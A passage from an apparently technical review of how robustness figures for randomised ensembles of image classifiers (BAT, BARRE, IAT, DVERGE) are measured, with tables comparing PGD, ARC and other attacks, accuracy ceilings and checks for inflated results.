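| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% | 66.39% | 67.92% | 59.43% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% | 66.08% | 66.96% | 59.20% |
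| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% | 69.16% | 70.16% | 65.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% | 69.91% | 71.48% | 62.95% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% | 68.35% | 74.66% | 60.15% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% | 34.60% | 41.91% | 28.92% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% | 47.61% | 49.62% | 42.09% |

In all 16 comparisons, BAT is ahead of the single network under PGD and behind it under ARC. WideResNet-28-4, a narrower version of the network in the original experiments, gained 12 points under PGD. This is close to the 13 points claimed in 2020, so the retrained pairs reproduce the original effect. The effect was weak under l2, where four of the five CIFAR-10 designs gained less than two points even under PGD.

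Most of the robust accuracy lost under ARC is lost because the ensemble sends one query in ten to its defenceless second member. This should lower robust accuracy by about a tenth of the single network's figure. Averaged over the five CIFAR-10 designs, that tenth is 5.0 points for l-infinity and 6.7 for l2, and the measured losses are 4.6 and 6.2 points.

Neither group ran both softmax PGD and ARC on the same BAT pair. ARC's 20-point lead on ResNet-20 is over PGD on averaged losses, and PGD on softmax outputs might have closed much of that gap. The BAT results may therefore overstate ARC's advantage over a well-chosen version of PGD, although the verdict on BAT does not change.

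### Why BAT looked strong under a weak attack

BAT's second member has good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. In the CIFAR-10 pair for l-infinity, it classified 77.64% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 75.96% for the first member, but none correctly under PGD. Its highest accuracy under attack was 0.13% across all the datasets and norms for which Dbouk and Shanbhag report the members separately.

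The training method explains both properties. The second member trains on pictures altered to fool the first, so it classifies them very well, but it never trains on pictures altered to fool itself. An attacker who follows the first member's gradient therefore tends to leave the second member correct. Following the second member's gradient fools it quickly but affects only a tenth of the answers.

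Averaging the two losses combines these conflicting directions, which weakens the attack. In the ResNet-20 result, the first member was sampled with probability 0.9 and overall accuracy was 61.10%, so the first member was still right on between 57% and 68% of the attacked pictures, depending on how often the second was right. PGD aimed at the first member alone leaves it right on only 46%.

The theorem behind BAT does not protect it from this problem, because the theorem's attacker pays a penalty for altering pictures. In the version with a fixed penalty λ per altered picture, a certain error is worth 1 to the attacker. The theorem applies to a pair whose first member has probability α only when

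α > max(λ, 1 − λ)

With α = 0.8, the value used in the experiments, λ has to be between 0.2 and 0.8. An attacker who fooled only the second member would then gain 0.2 but incur a penalty of more than 0.2, so a rational attacker would never do it. The attackers in the experiments face no penalty and can fool the second member whenever they cannot fool the first. As λ approaches zero, α has to approach 1, and the improvement guaranteed by the proof approaches zero.

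### The same attack on the pair and the single network

Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that BAT is worse than adversarial training, but they attack BAT's pair of networks with ARC and the single adversarially trained network with PGD. This favours the single network. Attacking both with ARC is fairer.

| Data and norm | First member alone, ARC | BAT pair, ARC | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
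| SVHN, l-infinity | 49.01% | 52.01% | +3.00 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 42.36% | 40.71% | −1.65 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 18.36% | 17.45% | −0.91 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 21.03% | 19.54% | −1.49 |
| SVHN, l2 | 65.50% | 60.15% | −5.35 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 61.13% | 55.44% | −5.69 |
| CIFAR-100, l2 | 31.88% | 28.92% | −2.96 |
| ImageNet, l2 | 45.96% | 42.09% | −3.87 |

For CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, BAT's shortfall drops from about five points to less than two. For SVHN under l-infinity, the pair seems to be three points better than its first member rather than worse.

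The SVHN advantage is almost certainly a failure of the attack. ARC can fool the first member on 50.99% of the pictures, which leaves at most the second member correct. On the other 49.01%, the attacker can fool the second member, which leaves at most the first. With sampling probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the pair's accuracy is then at most

0.1 × 50.99 + 0.9 × 49.01 = 49.2%

The bound hardly depends on the sampling probability and stays below 50.1% for any value from 0.5 to 1. ARC's figure of 52.01% is therefore too high, and the pair can be at most about 0.2 points better than its first member at a probability of 0.9. BAT looks less bad in a fair comparison than the 2022 paper suggests, but the comparison shows no case where BAT is worth using.

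### Ensembles trained for diversity

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested drawing a network at random from ensembles trained with DVERGE, ADP and TRS. Each ensemble had three ResNet-20s, all equally likely to be drawn. None of the nine networks was robust by itself.

Under adaptive PGD at 8/255, the DVERGE ensemble scored 43.36%, close to the 45.66% of an adversarially trained ResNet-20. ARC reduced the ensemble's score to 14.88%. On average, PGD left 1.3 of the three networks correct on each picture, while ARC left fewer than 0.5. Perturbations did transfer poorly between members, but an attacker could still find a single perturbation that fooled two or three of them.

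ARC was also stronger than adaptive PGD on TRS and ADP at the budgets tested. Its lead was large on TRS, but its lead on ADP disappeared when PGD ran for longer. ADP's weakness was unsurprising, because stronger attacks had already broken ADP and GAL as conventional ensembles by 2020.

IAT gave a smaller but more reliable gain. Under l2 attacks, choosing at random among eight independently trained ResNet-20s improved robust accuracy by less than three points over using one. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommended IAT as a baseline for future work on randomised ensembles, and used it as one when they tested BARRE.

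### How BARRE trains its members

Unlike BAT, BARRE includes each new member in the attack that generates its training examples, so no member ends up defenceless. The method works as follows:

1. Train the first member with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Copy the latest member's weights into a new member, and give all the members equal sampling probabilities.
3. For each batch of pictures, attack the current ensemble and update only the new member's weights on the attacked pictures.
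4. Every ten epochs (passes through the training data), recompute the sampling probabilities.
5. After 100 epochs, freeze the new member and return to step 2 until the ensemble is complete.

For two members, Dbouk and Shanbhag show what the training has to achieve. Let η₁ and η₂ be the members' separate adversarial risks, and let p be the share of pictures on which an attacker can fool either member but not both at once. When p is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂, the lowest possible risk is

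½ (η₁ + η₂ − p)

and equal probabilities achieve it. Otherwise the defender should use the better member alone. A good second member therefore has to be nearly as robust as the first while failing to different perturbations. Starting from the first member's weights helps with robustness, and training on attacks against the pair helps with diversity.

BARRE somewhat reduces the robustness of individual members to make a joint attack harder. In its five-member ResNet-20 ensemble, robust accuracy under ARC falls from 41.99% for the first member to 41.18%, 39.87%, 39.07% and 37.01% for the later ones, while the five IAT networks all stay close to 42%.

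OSP (optimal sampling probability), the procedure for setting the sampling probabilities, relies on the risk being a convex function of those probabilities. For each picture, the risk is the largest total probability of any group of members that the attacker can fool together. This is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex, and so is its average over pictures. A search that only moves downhill therefore won't get trapped in a poor local minimum.

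At step t, OSP attacks the training pictures and records gᵢ, the share of them on which member i is fooled. It then updates the probabilities:

α ← the valid set of probabilities closest to α − (a/t) · g

where a is the initial step size. Suppose four equally likely members give the wrong answer on 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the attacked pictures. With a = 0.1, the first update changes their probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.265, 0.255, 0.245 and 0.235. OSP then repeats the attack, because the best perturbations may have changed, and finally returns the probabilities with the lowest measured risk. For ensembles of two or three members, BARRE uses a short list of candidates instead of this search.

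OSP is guaranteed to approach the best probabilities only if the attack always finds the worst perturbation. With a weaker attack, OSP could favour members that only seem robust. The search for BAT's probabilities under adaptive PGD had this fault: it settled on 0.9, although ARC showed that 1 was better.

OSP contributed little to the final BARRE ensembles on CIFAR-10, whose reported accuracies are the same to two decimal places as those with equal probabilities. OSP was more useful for a MobileNetV1 ensemble trained with MRBoost, whose fifth member had a robust accuracy of only 33.40%. It dropped that member and raised the ensemble's accuracy from 48.05% to 48.91%.

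### Why BARRE trains with the weaker attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag chose adaptive PGD on averaged softmax outputs to train BARRE after comparing it with ARC. They paired one adversarially trained ResNet-20 with two versions of a second ensemble member, one trained with each attack, and tested both pairs with ARC.

The pair trained with ARC was considerably more accurate on clean test pictures but much less robust on test pictures under attack, although it was the more robust of the two on the training pictures. Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest that the networks learned to resist ARC's perturbations on the pictures they had seen without becoming robust in general. This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis, since the experiment covered only one network design and did not test why ARC's examples generalise badly.

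### How much BARRE gains

The next table compares BARRE with IAT and with the adversarially trained network that serves as the first member of each ensemble. The budget is 8/255 under l-infinity. The ensembles have five members, or four for ResNet-18, and the attack on them is ARC-R.

| Data and network | Single | IAT | BARRE | BARRE's lead over single | BARRE's lead over IAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
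| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% | 5.36 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% | 3.69 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% | 3.41 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.11% | 3.42 | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV1 | 23.45% | 25.74% | 27.53% | 4.08 | 1.79 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.15% | 26.73% | 26.93% | 2.78 | 0.20 |

BARRE beats the single network by 3.8 points on average, but 2.8 of those points come from choosing at random among several robust networks, which IAT also does. BARRE's special training adds about one point. Its smallest leads over IAT could be due to chance, since five MobileNetV1 networks that differ only in their random initialisation vary by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, and the paper gives no spread for the ensembles.

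The case for BARRE is stronger when computation is limited. With five ResNet-20s, it reaches 47.35% at 81 million operations per picture, while a single MobileNetV1 reaches 46.22% at 312 million. With four ResNet-20s, BARRE reaches 46.44%, about the same as the 46.34% of a conventional MRBoost ensemble of four, and uses a quarter of the computation.

### Whether a single network would do as well

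Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that RobustBench excludes random defences because they often "only make gradient-based attacks harder but do not substantially improve robustness". If this is true of BARRE, its extra members do little more than hinder gradient-based attacks, and the ensemble is about as robust as one adversarially trained network.

How far the BARRE ensemble appears to outperform a single network depends on which published figures are compared. The lattice climber attack reduced the ensemble of ResNet-20s to 46.1%, and the 2022 paper gives 45.66% for a single adversarially trained ResNet-20, which puts the ensemble less than half a point ahead. But the 45.66% comes from PGD, with a slightly larger budget and a different training run. ARC reduces that network to 42.36%, which would give the ensemble a lead of almost four points.

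A better comparison for BARRE is its own first member, which scored 41.99% under ARC at a budget of 8/255. BARRE scored 46.1% under the lattice climber at a budget of 0.03, which corresponds to roughly 44.8% at 8/255. If both 8/255 figures are right, BARRE's lead is about 2.8 points instead of 5.4. The lead could be larger, because a stronger attack might also lower the first member's score, or smaller, because a stronger attack on the ensemble may exist.

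For IAT, matching a single network is close to the worst possible outcome, because its members are about equally robust and the ensemble cannot be less robust than their average. BARRE with equal probabilities could be less robust than its first member, because its later members are weaker. Its advantage depends entirely on how hard the members are to fool at the same time, and a weak attack would overestimate that difficulty.

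A like-for-like test would compare the full ensemble of published BARRE networks with its first member and with an IAT ensemble that shares that member. The evaluator would attack all three on the same test pictures at 8/255, using ARC-R, the lattice climber and PGD on softmax outputs, and keep the lowest accuracy for each picture. The evaluator should also tune ARC's step size separately for each defence, because a poor choice for any of them would distort the gap. Dbouk and Shanbhag used 2/255 for single networks and 8/255 for ensembles. Repeating the training from several random starts would show whether BARRE's lead of about one point over IAT is due to chance.

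## How to test a reported robustness figure

A reader can sometimes show that a reported figure is too high without running a new attack, using only the sampling probabilities and each member's robust accuracy when attacked alone. If this calculation is inconclusive, an evaluator has to attack the ensemble again, and a few checks make the result much more reliable.

### A ceiling from the members' own accuracies

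Suppose the defender draws member 1 with probability α and member 2 with probability 1 − α. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) sort the test pictures into five kinds by what an attacker can do within the budget.

| What the attacker can do | Share of pictures | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but not both at once | p₁ | the larger of α and 1 − α |
| Fool both at once | p₂ | 1 |
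| Fool only member 1 | p₃ | α |
| Fool only member 2 | p₄ | 1 − α |
| Fool neither | p₅ | 0 |

The ensemble's adversarial risk is the average of the last column:

η(α) = p₁ · max(α, 1 − α) + p₂ + p₃ α + p₄ (1 − α)

The members have risks η₁ = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ and η₂ = p₁ + p₂ + p₄ on their own. As α rises, the ensemble's risk therefore changes at a constant rate of η₁ − η₂ − p₁ when α is below one half, and η₁ − η₂ + p₁ when α is above it. Equal probabilities are thus best when p₁ is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂, which is the condition behind BARRE's training.

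Published evaluations rarely give p₁, but a ceiling on accuracy doesn't need it. On each picture, the attacker can at least fool the most probable of the members that are vulnerable there. The resulting error is smallest overall when the members' vulnerable pictures coincide as far as possible. With the members sorted from the lowest risk to the highest, and η₀ = 0, this gives

η ≥ Σᵢ (ηᵢ − ηᵢ₋₁) · max(αᵢ, …, α_M)

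For two members with robust accuracies A₁ and A₂, where the first is the more robust and at least as probable, the inequality becomes

robust accuracy ≤ α A₁ + (1 − α)(1 − A₁ + A₂)

A looser bound holds for every choice of sampling probabilities:

η ≥ the smallest value of η_k / k, for k from 1 to M

The defender does best when it picks each of the k most robust members with equal probability and no perturbation fools two of them. The attacker then causes an error 1/k of the time, on a share η_k of the pictures.

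The members' measured accuracies are also only upper bounds, but a weak attack on the members can only make the ceiling too high. A reported figure that exceeds the ceiling for the same pictures and budget must therefore still be higher than the true robust accuracy.

### BAT figures that were impossible

In the CIFAR-10 pair that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained with BAT in 2022 for l-infinity, the first member had a robust accuracy of 45.66% under PGD, and the second had none. With sampling probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ceiling is

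0.9 × 45.66% + 0.1 × 54.34% = 46.5%

The ensemble's measured accuracy under adaptive PGD was 61.10%, which is 14.6 points too high. The ceilings in the next table are calculated from the members' published accuracies and do not appear in either paper.

| Data and norm | First member, PGD | Ceiling for the pair | Pair, adaptive PGD | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 45.66% | 46.5% | 61.10% | 14.6 |
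| SVHN, l-infinity | 53.55% | 52.8% | 65.99% | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 22.29% | 27.8% | 33.37% | 5.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 24.33% | 29.5% | 35.92% | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 62.43% | 60.0% | 69.21% | 9.3 |
| SVHN, l2 | 68.35% | 64.7% | 74.66% | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l2 | 34.60% | 37.7% | 41.91% | 4.2 |
| ImageNet, l2 | 47.61% | 48.1% | 49.62% | 1.5 |

All eight figures are impossible. The paper gives the sampling probability only as about 0.9, but the conclusion holds for any value above roughly 0.8. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the figures are impossible at any sampling probability, because the looser bound limits the pair's accuracy to 50% or the first member's accuracy, whichever is higher.

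The original BAT result from 2020 was also suspect. The ensemble's first member scored 46% alone, and the pair scored 55% with sampling probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. To reach that score, the second member would have needed a robust accuracy of at least 37% by itself, but the second members that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained had practically none.

The best sampling probability, α, was another warning. For two members, true robust accuracy plotted against α forms two straight lines that meet at α = 0.5, so a unique peak can occur only at 0, 0.5 or 1. Under adaptive PGD, BAT's accuracy peaked at about α = 0.9. A straight line through the CIFAR-10 pair's 45.66% at α = 1 and 61.10% at α = 0.9 would reach 123% at α = 0.5. Anyone who has tried several sampling probabilities can run this test without running more attacks.

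A similar test works for ensembles of three members, because Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that one of ten sets of sampling probabilities is always optimal. The defender can use one member alone, draw two equally, draw all three equally, or give one member a probability of one half and the others a quarter each. If any other set of probabilities appears to be more robust than all ten, the attack has missed stronger perturbations.

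The same paper states that BAT breaks a condition on ensemble size. If only the first member has any robustness, an ensemble can beat that member only if it has at least 1/η₁ members, rounded up. For the l-infinity CIFAR-10 pair, 1/0.543 is 1.84, so two members are enough and BAT meets the condition. It fails when the first member's robust accuracy is above 50%, as in the l2 pair on CIFAR-10, which would need three members.

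### What the ceiling misses

The ceiling also applies to figures from stronger attacks. It confirms that ARC's 52.01% for the BAT pair on SVHN under l-infinity is too high, but only if the ceiling is calculated from ARC's result for the first member. With PGD's 53.55% for that member, the ceiling would be 52.8%, and ARC's figure would fall below it. It is therefore worth using the strongest available attack on the members, even when the ensemble is the main interest.

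Comparing the DVERGE result with the ceiling would not have shown that the 43.36% from adaptive PGD was misleading. All three networks had no robustness of their own and were equally likely to be drawn, so the ceiling was 66.7%, well above that figure. The ceiling allows for the possibility that no perturbation fools two networks at once, and only an attack can show whether that is true.

The ceiling is useless for ensembles of adversarially trained members. The five ResNet-20s trained with BARRE have risks between 58.0% and 63.0% when attacked separately, so the looser bound allows up to 87.4% robust accuracy, which is higher than the ensemble's 76.28% accuracy on clean pictures. The check works best when one member is weak and the defender rarely draws it.

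An ensemble's true robust accuracy cannot be lower than the weighted average of its members' true robust accuracies. If an attack reduces the ensemble's accuracy below the weighted average of the members' reported figures, at least one of those figures is too high. For example, ARC reduced the robust accuracy of the l-infinity BAT pair on CIFAR-100 to 17.45%. The first member's robust accuracy was 22.29% under PGD, which would put the lower bound for the pair at 20.1%, so PGD must have overestimated that member's robustness. ARC reduced the same member to 18.36% when attacking it alone, which lowers the bound to 16.5%.

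### Fixing the random draw

Another test is to remove the randomness and attack what remains. Lucas and colleagues took three defences that add random noise to the picture and made each one use the same noise for every query. Randomised smoothing was about as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise once it used five or more noisy copies. The second defence, which uses an energy-based model to clean up the noisy picture, was almost equally robust either way.

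The third, DiffPure, cleans the picture with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with a single fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of its robustness comes from the cleaning step. The 21-point drop from fresh noise to a single fixed pattern is harder to interpret, because fresh noise could make the defence more robust or only make the attack less effective. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomised defence also evaluate a deterministic version.

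Fixing the draw in a randomised ensemble leaves a single member. A tester can therefore cover every possible draw by attacking each member alone and averaging the resulting accuracies, weighted by the sampling probabilities. The ensemble's reported accuracy minus this average is the gain attributed to random drawing.

| Ensemble on CIFAR-10, l-infinity | Attack | Average of members | Ensemble | Gain from drawing, in points |
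|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, 2 members | PGD | 41.1% | 61.10% | 20.0 |
| BAT, 2 members | ARC | 38.1% | 40.71% | 2.6 |
| IAT, 5 members | ARC, ARC-R on the ensemble | 42.1% | 45.77% | 3.7 |
| BARRE, 5 members | ARC, ARC-R on the ensemble | 39.8% | 47.35% | 7.5 |

The gain is the part of a figure that deserves most suspicion, because a weak attack can inflate it.

Attacking each of the M members separately also gives M perturbations per picture to try on the whole ensemble. If a more elaborate attack does worse than the best of these, it is probably faulty.

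### Comparing gradient attacks with a blind search

Gradient attacks can fail when a defence makes gradients misleading without making the classifier more robust. Lucas and colleagues test for this by comparing PGD with a search that uses no gradients. They choose one to six directions in the space of pictures and try every point on a grid within the budget. They also try the same number of random points and run PGD restricted to the chosen directions. If the search without gradients fools the classifier on pictures where PGD fails, the gradients are probably misleading.

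They tried the test, with an l2 budget of 0.5, on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. The table shows the share of vulnerable pictures that each method found, out of all those found by at least one method.

| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
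| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

On the undefended network, ten runs of PGD found everything. On the defended one, even 20 runs found less than the grid did.

Lucas and colleagues designed the search for deterministic defences, but it also suits randomised ensembles, because an evaluator can compute the expected accuracy exactly at every grid point. In the two-member example, a grid of 51 by 51 points across the budget includes (0.84, 0) at budget 1.0, which fools member 1. At budget 1.2 it includes (0.816, 0.816), which fools both members. The search gives the correct accuracy at both budgets, whereas adaptive PGD is wrong at 1.0 and a single pass of ARC is wrong at 1.2.

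The choice of directions matters much more for real pictures. A few random directions among 3,072 are unlikely to include the ones in which the members are weak. It is better to use each member's gradient as a direction. For linear members and two classes, the best l2 perturbation can always be built from these gradients, provided the limits on colour values don't interfere. For five members, a grid with nine points per direction has 59,049 points, which is feasible for a sample of pictures. A coarse grid can still miss a small region. In the two-member example at budget 1.2, nine points per direction would find only perturbations that fool one member.

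### Checking the attack's code

Programs that implement the same attack can differ considerably in how well they carry it out. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called AttackBench to compare 102 attacks on nine neural networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack had the same query limit, with each forward or backward pass through a network counting as one query. AttackBench keeps the best perturbation found during a run, whereas many software libraries return the last one.

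AttackBench gives each attack an optimality score, which compares the attack's curve of accuracy against budget with the best results from all the attacks combined. A score of 100% means no other attack did better at any budget. A few attacks, including Auto-PGD, did consistently well, but scores depended heavily on the software library used. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues often trace these differences to details such as the number of restarts or the loss function. They also found that some library attacks crashed under certain conditions or mishandled class labels.

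Attacks on randomised ensembles are easy to get wrong. An evaluator can first run the attack code on the two-member example, where the correct answers are 50% at an l2 budget of 1.0 and 0% at 1.2. This can expose, for instance, a version of ARC that rejects ties. The next step is to reproduce a published result, such as ARC-R's 47.35% on the BARRE ResNet-20s, before attacking anything new.

### Combining attacks picture by picture

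No attack wins on every kind of ensemble, so a careful evaluation uses several and keeps the lowest expected accuracy for each picture. Suppose two attacks on a two-member ensemble give these results on four pictures:

| Attack | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Second | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Lower of the two | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% |

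Each attack alone suggests 50%, but together they show that the true figure is at most 25%.

Scripts written for single classifiers often stop attacking a picture as soon as one attack produces a wrong label. This saves time and does no harm with a single classifier. With a randomised ensemble, it could end the search when the attack has fooled only a member that the defender draws one time in ten. The evaluator should continue until every member misclassifies the picture or the compute budget runs out.

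Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, studied how to choose such a combination when computation is limited. A greedy algorithm built the combination from a pool of minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier. At each step, it spent queries where they brought the largest gain in optimality per query. They used 17 defended networks to choose the combinations and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 images per network.

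With 12,000 queries per image, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test networks under l1, on 12 under l2 and on 10 under l-infinity. The gains under l-infinity were less than one percentage point on every network. Under l2 they were sometimes larger, and on one ImageNet network optimality rose from 93.7% to 98.4%. AutoAttack therefore remains a reasonable choice for testing a single deterministic network only under l-infinity.

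These scores are relative to the pool of attacks, so a combination with 99% optimality could still be far from the true minimum if every attack in the pool had the same weakness. None of the 30 networks in the study is a randomised ensemble. A shared weakness could easily occur with randomised ensembles, because attacks that average over the members have the same fault. For these ensembles, it makes more sense to combine ARC-R, the lattice climber, PGD on averaged softmax outputs and attacks on each member alone, since they fail in different situations.

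Minimum-norm attacks also need some adaptation, because an ensemble has a separate minimum perturbation for each level of error. An evaluator can record the shortest perturbation found for each level and use those lengths to calculate the accuracy at any budget.

### Iterations, budgets and test pictures

An evaluator should increase the number of iterations until accuracy stops falling. Scionis and colleagues found diminishing returns on the ImageNet network just mentioned, where optimality was 96.7% with 4,000 queries, 97.9% with 8,000 and 98.4% with 12,000. Accuracy can stabilise even when the attack targets the wrong average. If accuracy rises with more computation, as it did in the restart test on adaptive PGD, that is a clear sign of this error.

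Scionis and colleagues also found that rankings of defences can change with the budget. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Accuracy at several budgets is therefore more informative than a single number. It also lets readers check for errors, because true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows.

The number of test pictures limits how small a difference an evaluation can detect. At an accuracy of around 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 pictures and 1 point with 10,000. BARRE's average lead over IAT is about one point, so a test on 1,000 pictures could easily miss it. Testing both ensembles on the same pictures helps because much of the chance variation cancels out.

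A report should give the norm, the budgets, the sampling probabilities, the accuracy of each member on its own, and the quantity the attack averages. Without these, a reader can't calculate the ceiling or tell which attack the evaluator ran.

### What RobustBench and AutoAttack do with random defences

RobustBench excludes randomised ensembles from its leaderboard. It also requires defences to have gradients that are generally not zero and to work without an optimisation procedure for each picture. Defences that break these rules usually need an attack designed for them, and such attacks are hard to standardise. The criticism of these defences in the package's documentation does not apply to those with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing.

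The exclusion is reasonable for a leaderboard that relies on a standard test, but it does not show that randomised ensembles are weak. RobustBench treats AutoAttack as only part of an evaluation and welcomes results from adaptive attacks on the defences it lists, especially where AutoAttack issues a warning that its robustness figure may be too high.

AutoAttack has a separate setting for randomised defences, which runs two versions of Auto-PGD and averages the gradients over repeated random draws. For a randomised ensemble, this amounts to adaptive PGD with a sampled average instead of an exact one. Like adaptive PGD, it can settle between the members' boundaries, and the sampling adds noise that an evaluator could avoid by running every member. A robustness figure from this setting is therefore no more trustworthy than one from adaptive PGD.

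### An attacker who may try again

Expected accuracy covers only one attempt. If a perturbation fools half the draws, an attacker who submits it three times succeeds at least once with probability 87.5%.

Lucas and colleagues measured this effect on randomised smoothing. Accuracy fell as the attacker resubmitted the same picture, even when each answer came from a vote over 100 noisy copies. Accuracy stayed the same when the noise was fixed.

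No new attack is needed to calculate accuracy after N attempts. The perturbation with the highest chance of success on one query is also the best one to resubmit. If pⱼ is the ensemble's expected accuracy on attacked picture j, then

accuracy after N attempts = (1/n) Σⱼ pⱼ^N

If an attacker gets N attempts at each picture, the evaluator has to raise each picture's accuracy to the power N before averaging. Suppose one ensemble is always right on half the attacked pictures and always wrong on the rest, while another is right half the time on every picture. Both have an expected accuracy of 50%, but the average chance of being right on all three of three attempts is 50% for the first and 12.5% for the second.

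Retries are especially damaging to BAT. In the l-infinity pair on CIFAR-10, ARC failed to fool the first member alone on 42.36% of pictures, but could fool the second on all of them. On those 42.36%, an attacker who targets the second member succeeds one time in ten. On the rest, the attacker can fool the first member and succeed at least nine times in ten. These figures give the following upper limits on accuracy.

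| Attempts allowed | First member alone | BAT pair, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4% | 43.9% |
| 3 | 42.4% | 30.9% |
| 10 | 42.4% | 14.8% |
| 50 | 42.4% | 0.2% |

With unlimited attempts, an ensemble is safe only on pictures where the attacker cannot fool any member, so its accuracy can be no higher than that of its least robust member. For the BARRE ResNet-20s, the ensemble's accuracy is at most 37.01%, compared with 41.99% for the first member under ARC. The defender would probably do better to use the first member alone against a sufficiently persistent attacker.

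A defender could try to prevent retries by choosing the member with a secret function of the picture, so that identical pictures always go to the same member. But the attacker could change a single colour value by one level before each attempt, which would usually leave the perturbation effective and trigger a new draw. Limiting the number of attempts would work better, if the defender can recognise near-identical pictures or block users who submit too many.
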